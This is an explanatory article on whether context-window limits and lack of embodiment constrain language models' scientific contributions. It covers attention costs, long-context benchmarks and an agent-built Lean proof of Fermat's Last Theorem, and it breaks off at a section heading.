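# Do context-window length and lack of embodiment limit what language models can contribute to science?

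## What a context window and embodiment are, and why they might limit research

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Scientists use such models to search the literature, write code and look for proofs. A model can take only a limited amount of text into account at one time (its context window), and it has no body with which to run an experiment. Some writers hold that these two facts cap what language models can contribute to science. Others reply that they matter little for theoretical work, and that notes, software and laboratory machines can make up for them elsewhere.

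A survey of neuroscience and AI by Shankar, Pan and colleagues (2025) lists both embodiment and memory among six gaps in current systems. The other four are causal reasoning, energy use, interpretability and adaptability.

### Tokens, weights and attention

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are short words, pieces of longer words or single characters. According to Google's *Understand and count tokens*, 100 tokens are about 60 to 80 English words, so a token is roughly three quarters of a word.

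What a model has learned is stored in its weights, typically billions of numbers. During training, software repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the model gives a higher probability to the token that actually came next in the training text. After release the weights normally stay fixed, so reading a new paper leaves no trace in them. Continual learning, meaning lasting learning from experience after release, would change this. The model can still pick up a pattern from the material in its context window, such as notation defined on a paper's first page. Researchers call this in-context learning, and it lasts only as long as the material stays in the window.

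Attention is the step that connects one token with the others. Inside the model each token becomes a vector, a list of numbers, which passes through a stack of layers. In every layer the model computes three shorter vectors from each token: a query, a key and a value. It multiplies the current token's query with the key of each token up to that point, which gives a score for how relevant each one is. It then turns the scores into proportions that add up to one and sums the values in those proportions. In symbols,

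$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

where $Q$, $K$ and $V$ hold the queries, keys and values, $d_k$ is the length of a key, and softmax is the function that makes the proportions. Each layer does this several times in parallel, in separate "heads".

The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can take into account at one time. The question, any documents, the model's own reasoning and its answer must all fit within it. A token outside the window has no key and no value, so it cannot influence what the model writes next.

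### What a long window costs

The keys and values of earlier tokens do not change when new tokens arrive, so the software keeps them in memory instead of computing them again. For each token it stores

$$2 \times \text{layers} \times \text{key-value heads} \times \text{head dimension} \times \text{bytes per number}$$

bytes. The 2 is there because every token has both a key and a value. Take a model with 80 layers, 8 key-value heads, a head dimension of 128 and 2 bytes per number. The product is 327,680 bytes per token, and a million tokens need about 328 gigabytes. That is for a single conversation. A model with 70 billion weights, at 2 bytes each, itself takes up 140 gigabytes, so the text would need more than twice as much memory as the model.

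This example is only illustrative, because developers of the leading closed models tend not to publish these dimensions and engineers can shrink the total. The example already includes one such reduction, since it uses 8 key-value heads. With 64, the same text would need 2.6 terabytes. Storing each number in one byte would halve the 328 gigabytes.

As a text gets longer, the computation needed to process it grows faster than the memory. Every token has to be compared with every earlier one, so a text twice as long needs about four times as many comparisons. A million tokens need some 500 billion comparisons in each head of each layer that attends to the whole text. Processing a longer text becomes more expensive but never impossible, and prices reflect the expense. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the product page for a model from September 2026, lists a price of $10 per million input tokens, which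 doubles for the whole request once the prompt passes 272,000 tokens. A prompt of 270,000 tokens therefore costs $2.70 and one of 900,000 tokens costs $18, nearly seven times as much for a little over three times the text.

### How much fits

By late 2026 the leading models had converged on context windows of about a million tokens. *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, a page from the AI testing firm Artificial Analysis, gives 1 million for Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's top generally available model. TrustList's directory entry *GPT-6.2 Astra* gives 1,050,000 for OpenAI's newest model, with at most 922,000 for input. AI Toolbox gives 1,048,576 for Google's Gemini 4 models. The OpenAI and Google figures both cover input and output together. Users do not always get the full window, and in the Gemini app those without a paid plan get 32,000 tokens.

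Converting these numbers into pages is imprecise. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (max)* equates a million tokens with about 1,500 A4 pages, or some 670 tokens a page. But models split text into tokens differently. *Claude Context Window*, a software vendor's guide, puts a million tokens at only about 555,000 words for some recent Claude models, compared with 750,000 by the usual rule of thumb. Mathematical notation also tends to break into more tokens than prose does. The estimates below allow for this. The proof is Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which runs to 129 pages with the companion paper by Richard Taylor and Wiles.

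| Text | Assumption | Tokens (estimate) | Share of a 1-million window |
|---|---|---|---|
| One research paper | 8,000 words | 10,000 to 14,000 | about 1% |
| A 129-page proof | 670 tokens a page, or double that for notation | 86,000 to 170,000 | 9 to 17% |
| Reading behind a doctorate | 300 papers and 20 books of 400 pages | about 9 million | nine windows |

The doctorate figure depends heavily on how much one thinks a student reads, but halving it would change little. A context window can easily hold a single paper or a long proof, but not everything a researcher reads over a career.

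The comparison is a bit unfair to the models, though, because no student remembers 300 papers word for word either. Most of what a researcher has read survives as general knowledge, and a model's weights similarly hold a compressed, imperfect version of far more text than anyone could read. The weights don't contain recent work or the history of the particular project. TrustList lists GPT-6.2 Astra's knowledge cutoff as 18 May 2026, six months before its release.

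A long project eventually fills the context window. For such projects, researchers usually run the model as an agent, which uses tools and acts on the results in a loop. The software around the model, called a harness, supplies the tools, files and instructions and restarts the model when the window is full. Some harnesses use compaction, which replaces older text with a summary to make room. The summary may omit knowledge that the agent never wrote down because it seemed obvious at the time.

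A model's advertised context window is the most it can take in at once, but it may perform a given task well only up to some shorter length, called its effective context for that task.

### Three meanings of embodiment

Embodiment means having sensors and actuators to observe and change the physical world. People who say language models lack it can mean quite different things.

People who say that language models lack embodiment may mean that the models can't sense the world. The leading models already have some of this ability, since GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 accept images as well as text, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026) lists audio and video as inputs too. A model can examine a photograph of a gel or a telescope image, but someone else usually decides where to point the camera or telescope.

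People who say language models lack embodiment may mean that the models can't act in the physical world. But a language model's text output can be a command to a machine. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports results from a preliminary test of how well language models understand, plan and act in the real world. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 79 and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 75. Progress has been quick. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that the model scored 64.9% on a simulated robotics benchmark, against 27.6% for its immediate predecessor, Fable 5.1. Anthropic ran that test itself, and simulated objects are easier to handle than real glassware.

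Embodiment can also mean having learned through acting. A chemist who has run a reaction a hundred times may notice that the colour is slightly off without being able to explain how. This is tacit knowledge, which is skill or judgement that its holder cannot fully put into words, so it is scarce in written training data.

Research tasks differ in which of these they need. An astronomer who works from archives needs observations but never touches the telescope. A routine assay needs precise movements, which a machine can make without any feel for the work. Cell culture that keeps failing for no clear reason may need someone with hands-on experience. External equipment can let a model sense and act, most fully in a self-driving laboratory, where software chooses experiments and machines carry them out. Learning through acting is harder to add, because the model's weights do not change while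 it works. A developer would have to train the model on physical experience beforehand, or the model would have to rely on whatever it can record in its notes.

### The argument from the two limits, and the reply

The case that the two limits constrain science runs roughly like this:

1. Serious research has to take account of a large body of material: the earlier literature, the project's own failed attempts, and the details of its data and methods.
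2. A model in use can draw only on its weights, which stop at a date, and on what is in its context window.
3. A project of months or years produces more relevant material than the window holds, and people never write some of it down.
4. So a model will lack part of what a long project depends on.
5. Only observation or experiment can settle many claims about the physical world, and good experiments often take skill that people acquire with their hands.
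6. A model has no sensors or actuators of its own and has not learned by handling things.
7. So a model cannot settle such claims, and its contribution stops at what others have already observed and written down.

The reply starts from theoretical research:

1. Theoretical research consists of reading, reasoning, calculating and writing, all of which a model can do as text or hand to a computer.
2. A long piece of theory breaks into parts, and each part fits in a window together with the few earlier results it uses.
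3. Notes and files can hold everything else until the model needs it.
4. A verifier, meaning anything that can tell a researcher that a result is wrong, often exists in software. Simulations are one example. Another is Lean, a programming language for mathematics in which a computer checks every step of a proof.
5. So neither limit stops a model from contributing to theory.
6. In experimental fields, people or machines can carry out the model's instructions and send back the results, much as senior scientists direct experiments that others perform.

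Much of the dispute over context windows is about whether research can be divided into parts that fit in one. A proof is built from such parts, since a lemma, once proved, can be used without its proof. An investigation into why an instrument drifts may not divide this way, because the clue can be in any of several thousand log entries and nobody knows beforehand which one to keep. For embodiment, the open question is how much information is lost when a person does the physical work and describes it to the model in writing.

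Theory involves more than text and calculation. Theorists also choose which problems deserve a year of work, and often cannot explain how. If that is tacit knowledge, theoretical work involves it too, though acquiring it requires no laboratory.

Some evidence already supports the reply. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that in testing before release the models solved two open problems in the physics of black holes and designed three working electronic devices from scratch. The black-hole results fit the view that theoretical work consists of text and calculation. The devices go slightly beyond it, because a circuit design is a text or image file, but whether the circuit works depends on the physical hardware.

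### The Novelty Horizon

A much stricter version of the first argument appeared in November 2026. Kimuya, Mwadulo and Kinyua (2026), in *The Novelty Horizon, $H_N$*, argue that a language model cannot reliably perform any task beyond a boundary that its training data set. They describe the model's knowledge by three things, $B_P = (t_p, \Omega_{\text{train}}, C_{\text{train}})$: the latest date in the training data, the region of examples which the data cover, and the statistical associations which the model has learned. A task lies beyond the horizon if it meets at least one of these conditions:

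1. It needs an output outside the convex hull of $\Omega_{\text{train}}$, which is the smallest region that contains all the training examples and every blend of them.
2. It needs causal reasoning that the associations in $C_{\text{train}}$ do not contain.
3. It concerns facts that first became available after $t_p$.

Kimuya and colleagues hold that larger models, more data and better prompts cannot get a model past the horizon, and that performance beyond it collapses instead of declining gradually. They would use models for summaries, code completion and first hypotheses, and have human scientists design new experimental set-ups and discover causes.

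Their experiment concerns a circuit with diodes that limit the voltage. A model of the GPT-5.2 class wrote a script to generate measurements from such a circuit, first given only the basic voltages and currents and then given the full experimental procedure. The researchers compared both data sets with real measurements. In a real circuit, the voltage and current readings each carry their own noise, so Ohm's law never fits exactly, and the typical mismatch was about $5.8 \times 10^{-3}$ ohms. In the generated data it was about $5.3 \times 10^{-17}$ ohms, no more than rounding error, because the script had calculated one quantity from the other. The data generated from the full procedure also failed to reproduce the experiment, because all the voltages fell below 0.3 volts, outside the range in which the diodes limit the voltage.

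This experiment is a good warning against presenting generated numbers as data. It is weaker evidence about what models can contribute to science, because a physicist who had never seen the circuit couldn't have produced its measurements by reasoning alone either. The physicist would probably have built a better noise model and then measured the circuit. The experiment also tested only one class of model on one circuit.

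The definitions also have problems. In a space with thousands of dimensions, nearly every new point falls outside the convex hull of any realistic number of examples, so under the condition on outputs, many tasks that models do well would count as beyond the horizon. The condition on dates doesn't account for the context window. Kimuya and colleagues write that the model has "no mechanism for incorporating information" from after its training, but a user can provide one by pasting in a paper published last week.

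They treat the context window as a hard limit, "typically 4K–128K tokens", beyond which information is inaccessible. Those sizes are out of date. The GPT-5.2 class that they tested already had a window of 400,000 tokens, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.2 ‘Garlic’ with 400K Context Window for Enterprise Coding*, and the leading models of November 2026 hold about eight times the upper figure. This doesn't refute their argument, since larger windows are still limited, but an example that depends on a few long papers exceeding the window no longer works.

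Kimuya and colleagues also name ways to cross the horizon, including connecting the model to a physical simulator and letting it keep learning from new experimental results. They add that a model with a simulator "would no longer be a pure LLM". This narrows the disagreement a good deal, because both sides accept that a bare model lacks something. The remaining disagreement is partly about whether a model with tools still counts as a language model. Since researchers mostly use models with tools, it seems more useful to judge the combination.

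### Two kinds of limit

Limits on what a system can do at all differ importantly from limits on how quickly, cheaply and reliably it can do it. A limit is of the first kind if no amount of time, money or repetition would let the same system do the job. For example, a model with no connection to any equipment, and nobody to act for it, cannot measure the boiling point of a new compound. OpenAI's surcharge on long prompts is a limit of the second kind.

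How much the context window limits a model depends on whether the model can read and write files. Without files, it loses whatever no longer fits in the window. With them, it can store information outside the window and retrieve it later. Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that a machine with a small fixed set of internal states and an unlimited tape can carry out any computation that follows definite rules. In theory, a model with a bounded window and a large disk is similar. In practice, it has to select the right file and copy information in and out without mistakes. So for a model with files, the window mainly limits speed, cost and reliability.

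Reliability can still determine whether a model succeeds. Suppose a derivation has 500 steps and a model gets each one right 99% of the time. The chance that all 500 are right is $0.99^{500}$, or about 0.7%. If a verifier checks each step and the model can retry the ones that fail, the model needs about 505 attempts, assuming the retries are independent, which is only five more than a perfect reasoner would need. Without a verifier, the model would have to find its own mistakes, and nobody would know which of its derivations to trust. This is one reason to expect the context window to matter less in mathematics than in fields where the only check is a slow experiment.

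Cost limits also change over time. Artificial Analysis notes that GPT-6.2 Astra costs 20% less than GPT-6 Astra, released about two months earlier, and that the price of input the system has already stored fell from $1.00 to $0.40 per million tokens. Lower prices may make a project that is too expensive one year routine the next, but they would not help with a project that is impossible at any price.

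Tacit knowledge is the hardest case to classify. If a skill cannot be put into words, longer notes will never convey it, so a model that works only through text cannot acquire it. A model that controls equipment might reach the same result by trial and error, but it would need many more failed runs than an experienced technician, so its limit would be the time and money those runs take.

The two kinds of limit also require different evidence. One finished piece of work refutes the claim that models cannot do that kind of work at all. But it is weak evidence of reliability, and judging that requires knowing how many attempts failed, what they cost and how much people helped. A failure shows only what one system could not do with the tools and time it had.

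## A benchmark of long-context ability up to one million tokens

To measure a model's effective context, researchers give it the same kind of task at increasing lengths and see where its score drops. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ATLAS*, did this with 26 models and 6,438 questions covering eight abilities. They used eight lengths, doubling each time from 8K to 1M tokens. (K here means 1,024 tokens, so 1M is 1,048,576.)

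Long-context tests used to be much easier. In the needle-in-a-haystack test, popular from 2023, a model had to find one out-of-place sentence in a long text, and the leading models soon found it almost every time. Also in 2023, Nelson Liu and colleagues showed that models at the time often missed information in the middle of a text, a weakness they called "lost in the middle".

### What the models have to do

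ATLAS combines existing tests, some of which Huang and colleagues extended to new lengths.

MRCR (multi-round co-reference resolution) tests retrieval. The model reads a long conversation in which a user keeps asking for short pieces of writing, such as poems and essays. Eight of the requests are identical, and the model has to reproduce the response to a particular one, such as the third. The hard part is telling the eight similar responses apart, since finding one on the right topic is fairly easy. In ATLAS, an answer counts only if it matches exactly.

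OOLong tests aggregation, in which the model has to combine relevant facts scattered across the whole text, for example to work out which of two labels occurs more often. A model that finds nine tenths of the entries can still get the comparison wrong, although a nearly correct numerical answer earns partial credit.

GraphWalks tests multi-step reasoning over a long list of arrows between nodes. In the "parents" version, the model lists every node with an arrow to a given node, which takes one pass through the list. In the breadth-first search version, the model starts from one node, follows the arrows for a set number of steps, and lists the nodes it reaches. Each step depends on the previous one, and the next arrow can be anywhere in the list. The F1 score combines the share of listed nodes that are correct with the share of correct nodes that the model listed.

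In the in-context learning task, the model reads many labelled examples and must then label a new item in the same way. A longer text mostly means more examples, so the model rarely depends on any single one.

The remaining tests are closer to everyday work. For question answering, the model picks out the passages relevant to a question from many irrelevant ones. For code, it answers questions about a software project or fixes a bug in it. For memory, it recalls details from a very long conversation written by other language models. A final mixed category contains harder reading questions, 100 of which require analysis across several documents. The questions in this category keep their original lengths, so each model has only one score for it.

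### How the scoring works

For each ability, Huang and colleagues plot the score against the length and compute the area under the curve, divided by the range of lengths. With $s(\ell_i)$ as the score at length $\ell_i$, the formula is

$$\text{AUC} = \frac{\sum_{i=0}^{n-1} (\ell_{i+1}-\ell_i)\,\dfrac{s(\ell_i)+s(\ell_{i+1})}{2}}{\ell_n-\ell_0}$$

Each interval between neighbouring lengths contributes the average of the scores at its two ends, weighted by its width in tokens. Because the lengths double, the last interval, from 512K to 1M, covers 512K of the 1,016K tokens between 8K and 1M, which gives it 50.4% of the weight. The intervals up to 128K together carry 11.8%.

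Suppose a model scores 90 at every length up to 128K, then 80 at 256K, 60 at 512K and 40 at 1M. Its score for the full range is

$$\frac{120 \times 90 + 128 \times 85 + 256 \times 70 + 512 \times 50}{1016} \approx 64.2$$

The model scores 90 for the range up to 128K, so the relative loss in ATLAS would be 29%. But at 1M itself it scores 40, which is 56% less than at 128K. The ATLAS figures for "1M" are averages over all lengths up to 1M, so for a model whose scores fall steadily with length, they look considerably better than its performance on a text of a million tokens.

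It's possible to recover part of what the averaging hides. If $A_{128}$ and $A_{1M}$ are a model's two published averages for an ability, its average over only the stretch from 128K to 1M is

$$\frac{1016\,A_{1M} - 120\,A_{128}}{896}$$

The overall score is the harmonic mean of three numbers: the average for the three "foundational" abilities (retrieval, aggregation and reasoning), the average for the four applied abilities, and the score for the mixed category. A harmonic mean penalises a model for being weak in one of the three. Because the mixed category's score is the same for both ranges, the overall score tends to fall less than the two averages.

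### How much the models lose

The 26 models' overall scores were on average 24.3% lower for the full range than for the range up to 128K. Claude Opus 4.6's score dropped the least, by 8.5%, and the score of the Chinese model GLM-4.7, running without reasoning, dropped the most, by 60.5%. The last column below applies the formula above to the published averages.

| Model | Overall, up to 128K | Overall, up to 1M | Relative loss | Foundational, up to 128K | Foundational, 128K to 1M (calculated) |
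|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.1 | 70.5 | 8.5% | 89.0 | 75.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 74.6 | 67.8 | 9.2% | 89.4 | 77.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.8 | 68.5 | 12.0% | 86.4 | 63.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 71.6 | 59.1 | 17.4% | 82.5 | 53.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.7 | 58.2 | 21.0% | 88.0 | 54.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 69.9 | 51.9 | 25.8% | 69.1 | 43.3 |
| GLM-4.7, no reasoning | 39.9 | 15.8 | 60.5% | 43.4 | 13.3 |

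Up to 128K tokens, GPT-5.2 does about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 on the foundational tasks, but beyond that length it scores roughly 20 points lower. Seven of the 26 models move by at least two places in the overall ranking when the longer texts are included.

The loss also depends heavily on the ability tested, so a model's effective context can differ widely from one kind of task to another. GPT-5.2's retrieval average fell from 88.21 to 47.31 and its question-answering average from 74.87 to 30.51, while its in-context learning average for the full range was still 97.96. Gemini 3.1 Pro's retrieval average fell from 84.96 to 49.67, while its in-context learning average was 98.32. Another Chinese model, GLM-5, lost 80.6% on question answering but nothing on in-context learning. For many models, code scores fell comparatively little.

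GPT-5.2's retrieval result understates its ability, because Huang and colleagues cut out the middle of any text that was too long for a model. GPT-5.2 has a window of 400,000 tokens, so it received at most 76% of each 512K text and 38% of each 1M text. The scores at these two lengths make up 63% of the weight in the overall result.

A rough calculation suggests that the cut could explain most of the fall. Suppose GPT-5.2 finds passages as well at 256K as at shorter lengths. Suppose also that, after a cut, it can answer only if the passage it needs comes before the gap, because missing passages would throw off its count. It would then succeed about 38% as often as usual at 512K and 19% at 1M. Its average for the full range would be about 50, close to the measured 47.31. The same cut would do little damage to in-context learning, since the model would lose only some of its examples.

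Huang and colleagues acknowledge that scores drop beyond 128K tokens partly because models get worse at using long texts and partly because some texts don't fit in their windows. The 24.3% average drop reflects both causes, so it is a fair estimate of what a user would lose by giving these models longer texts, but it overstates how much worse the models get at using text that fits.

Models that reason in writing before they answer tended to lose less. Of the 15 such models, 11 lost under 25%. The 11 models that don't reason this way lost between 19.8% and 60.5%. This is only a correlation, and the two groups also differ in their training.

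High scores on the artificial tasks also don't guarantee high scores on the applied ones. At 128K tokens, GPT-5.2 ranked 3rd on the artificial tasks and 12th on the applied ones, while Kimi K2.6 ranked 18th on the artificial tasks and 6th on the applied ones. Across the 26 models, retrieval scores and code scores were almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of 0.07. Anyone choosing a model for research should probably give more weight to the applied tests, even though the artificial ones are easier to interpret.

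### Near misses

Besides length, the difficulty of a long text depends on how many things in it resemble the answer. Jain and Velingker (2026), in *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PREDICATELONGBENCH*, tested this at NVIDIA with a simple puzzle. The model reads a list of about 26,000 random eight-letter "words", or roughly 128K tokens. Somewhere in the list, five words in a row are in alphabetical order, and the model has to find them. In the harder versions, the model must find the longest ordered run without knowing its length, or the list also contains eight near misses, each made of five ordered words with two of the middle ones swapped.

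The table gives the percentage of 100 lists that each model solved at its high reasoning setting.

| Task | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the ordered run of five | 97 | 62 | 43 |
| Find the longest ordered run | 23 | 12 | 2 |
| Find the run of five, with eight near misses scattered through the list | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Find the run of five, with eight near misses close to it | 98 | 70 | 64 |

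Eight near misses among 26,000 words brought all three models' scores close to zero. When Jain and Velingker moved the near misses next to the correct run, the scores recovered completely, so the models can evidently tell a near miss from the right answer when the two are close together. The clustered version may be too easy, though, because a patch of nearly sorted words stands out and could act as a hint. That would explain why some models did better with clustered near misses than with none.

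Near misses hurt performance much less in word lists from real documents, which were up to 365K tokens long. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 61% to 49%, and GPT-5.4 stayed at 36%. The collapse to zero may therefore be partly specific to random strings.

The number of items matters as well as the number of tokens. When Jain and Velingker made lists of shorter words, fitting about 60,000 of them into the same 128K tokens, GPT-5.4's success rate fell from 92% to 10%. A spreadsheet with many short entries may therefore be harder for a model than an essay of the same length.

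The models failed most often because they ran out of output tokens. In the main experiments they had 16K tokens for reasoning and answer together, far too few to go through 26,000 words one by one. With 128K tokens, GPT-5.4 solved 92% of the basic puzzles instead of 62%. But when Jain and Velingker gave Claude Opus 4.6 64K tokens for five questions on which it had run out, it ran out again on some of them, and on the others it wrote 50K to 60K tokens and then declined to answer.

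A program of a few lines solves every version of this puzzle almost instantly. A model that can run code could write that program, so the results apply only to what a model can do by reading, without running code.

### Finding one document among ten thousand

A researcher could in principle replace a search engine with a model that has a large enough window, by pasting in the whole collection and asking which document answers the question. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested this with collections of 500 to 10,000 short documents, the largest of which came to about a million tokens. On questions from a web-search data set, Google's Gemini 3 Flash picked the right document 95.0% of the time from 500 documents and 16.2% from 10,000.

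This apparently severe failure may not be due to context length alone, because the larger collections also contained more misleading documents. Gollapudi and colleagues had collected up to 24 misleadingly similar documents for each of 400 questions. The collection of 500 contained the 400 correct answers and 100 other documents, while the collection of 10,000 contained all the misleading ones.

For comparison, they ran a conventional search method that turns the question and each document into vectors and picks the closest match. This method processes each document separately, so it doesn't need a long context, but its score still fell from 95.5% to 20.2%. Most of Gemini's decline therefore probably comes from the lookalikes. On another set of questions, the same method still found 79.5% of the answers among 10,000 documents, so not every collection of this size is as hard.

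Gollapudi and colleagues also trained a small model, BlockSearch, with 0.6 billion weights. With 500 documents, it matched the conventional method, finding 95.8% of the answers, but with 10,000 it found only 0.2%. Length clearly did extra damage here, and the researchers could see how because they had full access to the model.

The cause lies in the softmax step of attention. Suppose the relevant document scores $\Delta$ higher than each of $N$ irrelevant ones. Its share of the attention is then

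$$\frac{e^{\Delta}}{e^{\Delta}+N}$$

With $\Delta = 8$, the relevant document gets 86% of the attention when there are 500 others and 23% when there are 10,000, even though its score is the same. Gollapudi and colleagues call this attention dilution. In the layer where BlockSearch selects an answer, the relevant document's share of the output fell from 0.91 to 0.01 as the collection grew. The total size of the output shrank by only 36%, so the later layers received a strong signal that came almost entirely from irrelevant text.

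Two changes improved BlockSearch. One multiplies the relevance scores by a factor that grows with the logarithm of $N$, so that the gap between the relevant document and the rest widens as the collection grows. The other shortlists 256 documents partway through the model, and the later layers attend only to those. Together they raised BlockSearch from 0.2% to about 20% on the largest collection, roughly level with the conventional method.

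So attention dilution in this model was largely a design problem that its makers could fix without making it larger. It's less clear how far this explanation applies to the leading models. Gollapudi and colleagues looked inside only two models, both very small, and outsiders can't make the same measurements on Gemini. Even if in-context search becomes reliable, it may remain too expensive for routine use, because holding the collection in a model's memory takes about a thousand times as much space as an ordinary search index.

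### Whether newer models still decline

All of these results come from models that are now several versions old, and the decline in retrieval scores on longer texts has since shrunk a great deal. OpenAI reported that on an updated version of MRCR, again with eight identical requests, its model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 91.5% on texts of 256K to 512K tokens and 73.8% on texts of 512K to 1M. GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, scored 100.0% and 96.3%. Unlike the ATLAS averages, these scores cover particular ranges of length, so they directly show performance near the end of the window. The software developer and blogger Simon Willison wrote that OpenAI may have overcome a long-standing problem.

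In mid-2026, models still did clearly worse on multi-step searches when the context was longer. Agentpedia, a website about AI tools, reports GraphWalks results from Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5. On the breadth-first search task, Mythos 5 scored 91.1 at 256K tokens and 79.4 at 1M, a relative drop of 13%. The older Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 85.9 to 68.1, a relative drop of 21%. On the parents task, which takes only one pass through the list, Mythos 5 scored 97.5 at 1M. This suggests that Mythos 5 could find things in a million tokens quite reliably, and that its remaining difficulty was with searches in which each step depends on the previous one.

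| Model | Test | Shorter texts | Longer texts | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | MRCR | 91.5 (256K to 512K) | 73.8 (512K to 1M) | 19% |
| GPT-6 Astra | MRCR | 100.0 (256K to 512K) | 96.3 (512K to 1M) | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | GraphWalks, breadth-first | 85.9 (256K) | 68.1 (1M) | 21% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | GraphWalks, breadth-first | 91.1 (256K) | 79.4 (1M) | 13% |

In the table, each company's newer model loses less than its older one. The table doesn't show which company's models are better at long texts, because the two tests differ and OpenAI gave no MRCR scores for Claude or Gemini alongside its own.

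There is less evidence about the models released since, including Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4. They are unlikely to have become worse at retrieval. It is unclear whether they have closed the gap on breadth-first search or can now find an ordered run among scattered near misses.

Independent testing at these lengths is expensive, which may be one reason comparable figures are scarce. A full run of ATLAS takes about 1.7 billion input tokens per model. At TrustList's prices for GPT-6.2 Astra, including the surcharge on long prompts, the input alone would cost more than $20,000. The longest ATLAS texts would also exceed GPT-6.2 Astra's input limit.

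### What research needs from a long context

A literature review requires several of these abilities. Finding the study that reported a certain value is retrieval, and counting how many of 60 trials found an effect is aggregation. Papers on the same topic also resemble each other closely, so near misses are normal.

Reviews also often claim that nobody has tried something, and to support such a claim a model has to rule out every paper under review. Jain and Velingker ran a small experiment on this with a version of their puzzle in which each word had to contain certain letters. They asked for *all* matching runs instead of any one, although each list still contained exactly one. Gemini 3.1 Pro dropped from 93% to 59%, while GPT-5.4 dropped only from 95% to 93%. The answer was the same in both versions, so Gemini's extra errors came from having to be exhaustive.

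A million tokens hold roughly 70 to 100 papers, but a model seldom needs to read them all at once. Even the older models did well at the length of a single paper, so a model can read each paper separately, write down the reported values and let a program count them. This works when the reviewer knows beforehand what to extract. It works less well for finding connections nobody was looking for, such as two papers with opposite conclusions that used the same faulty batch of samples. A model would probably notice that only if it had both papers in context or had taken unusually thorough notes.

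GraphWalks is the closest match to a long derivation, since each step uses the results of earlier ones. The best models in ATLAS averaged almost 90 on the foundational tasks at lengths up to 128K tokens, so reading a 129-page proof such as Wiles's is roughly within reach. Proofs longer than the context window have to be split up anyway.

Mathematics requires much greater accuracy than the benchmark, however. An F1 score of 79 means that the model got most of the nodes right, but a single wrong step can invalidate a proof if no verifier catches it. The tests also ask for short answers to long inputs, so they don't measure whether a model can write the hundreds of consistent pages that a derivation requires, and a model that did very well on all of them could still change the meaning of a symbol halfway through its own argument.

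Analysing tables of numbers probably depends least on long context, because a model that can write programs doesn't need to read 60,000 entries to add them up. It mainly needs to understand how the data are organised, and the strong in-context learning scores are encouraging here. If a laboratory labels its samples in an odd way, a model can probably learn the convention from examples, even in a very long prompt. Free text, such as the log entries of a drifting instrument, is harder to process with a program, because someone has to read it and see which remark matters.

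The tests omit several parts of research. Huang and colleagues left out open-ended summaries because they found no reliable way to score them, so ATLAS doesn't test the most obvious product of a literature review. The tests also don't cover deciding which of two conflicting studies to trust, which often depends on knowledge that neither paper contains.

The benchmark's most important limitation may be that it always supplies a question with the text. A scientist reading old lab notebooks often has no question yet, and the useful discovery is that one page is strange. To test whether a model can make such discoveries, someone would have to hide anomalies in a long text, ask the model only whether anything looks interesting, and find judges who could recognise good answers besides the planted ones.

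## The formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem: work larger than any context window

In August 2026 a team of Claude agents finished the first complete proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean. The proof is roughly two hundred times as long as a million-token context window. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$ satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ for any whole number $n$ greater than 2. Wiles had published a proof in 1995, so the agents' task was formalisation, which means rewriting existing mathematics in a language like Lean.

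Formal proofs are much longer than printed ones. A mathematician leaves out steps that a trained reader can fill in and cites earlier papers for others, but a Lean proof must include every step, down to the axioms. The agents could build on Mathlib, the main community library of mathematics in Lean, and on files from two earlier human projects. Much of the number theory behind Wiles's proof did not exist in Lean, so the agents had to write it. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had been leading a human effort to formalise the theorem since 2024, with funding for five years.

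Anthropic reports that dozens of agents proved 30,300 theorems in 11 days, about 29,500 of which are used in the final proof. They wrote 13 million lines of Lean, more than five times the length of Mathlib. This took about six billion output tokens from an internal research model roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1. People occasionally told the agents what to prioritise but wrote no mathematics beyond the one-line statement of the goal.

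### How large the proof is in tokens

Lean code consists of fairly short lines with many symbols. A 14-line sample that Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) print in *Prove2Me*, their paper on the platform the agents used, comes to about 200 tokens by a rough count, or about 15 per line. On that assumption the size of the proof is

$$13 \text{ million lines} \times 15 \text{ tokens per line} \approx 195 \text{ million tokens},$$

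which would fill 195 windows of a million tokens. With 10 or 20 tokens per line, it would be 130 or 260 windows. About 2.5 million of the lines are boilerplate that software generated, and leaving them out brings the estimate down to about 158 windows.

The individual pieces are small, though. The average is about 440 lines per theorem (13 million lines divided by 29,511 theorems), or 6,600 tokens, which is less than 1% of a context window. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, a timeline of the run with excerpts from the agents' reasoning, mentions one proof of 7,300 lines. Even that is only about 110,000 tokens, or 11% of a window.

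The agents also wrote about 30 tokens for every token in the finished proof. The other 29 presumably went into reasoning, failed attempts, reviews and messages. If there were 50 agents, each wrote about 120 million tokens, enough to fill a million-token window 120 times. Each agent must therefore have lost its working memory repeatedly and kept only what it had stored elsewhere.

### Why the first attempts failed

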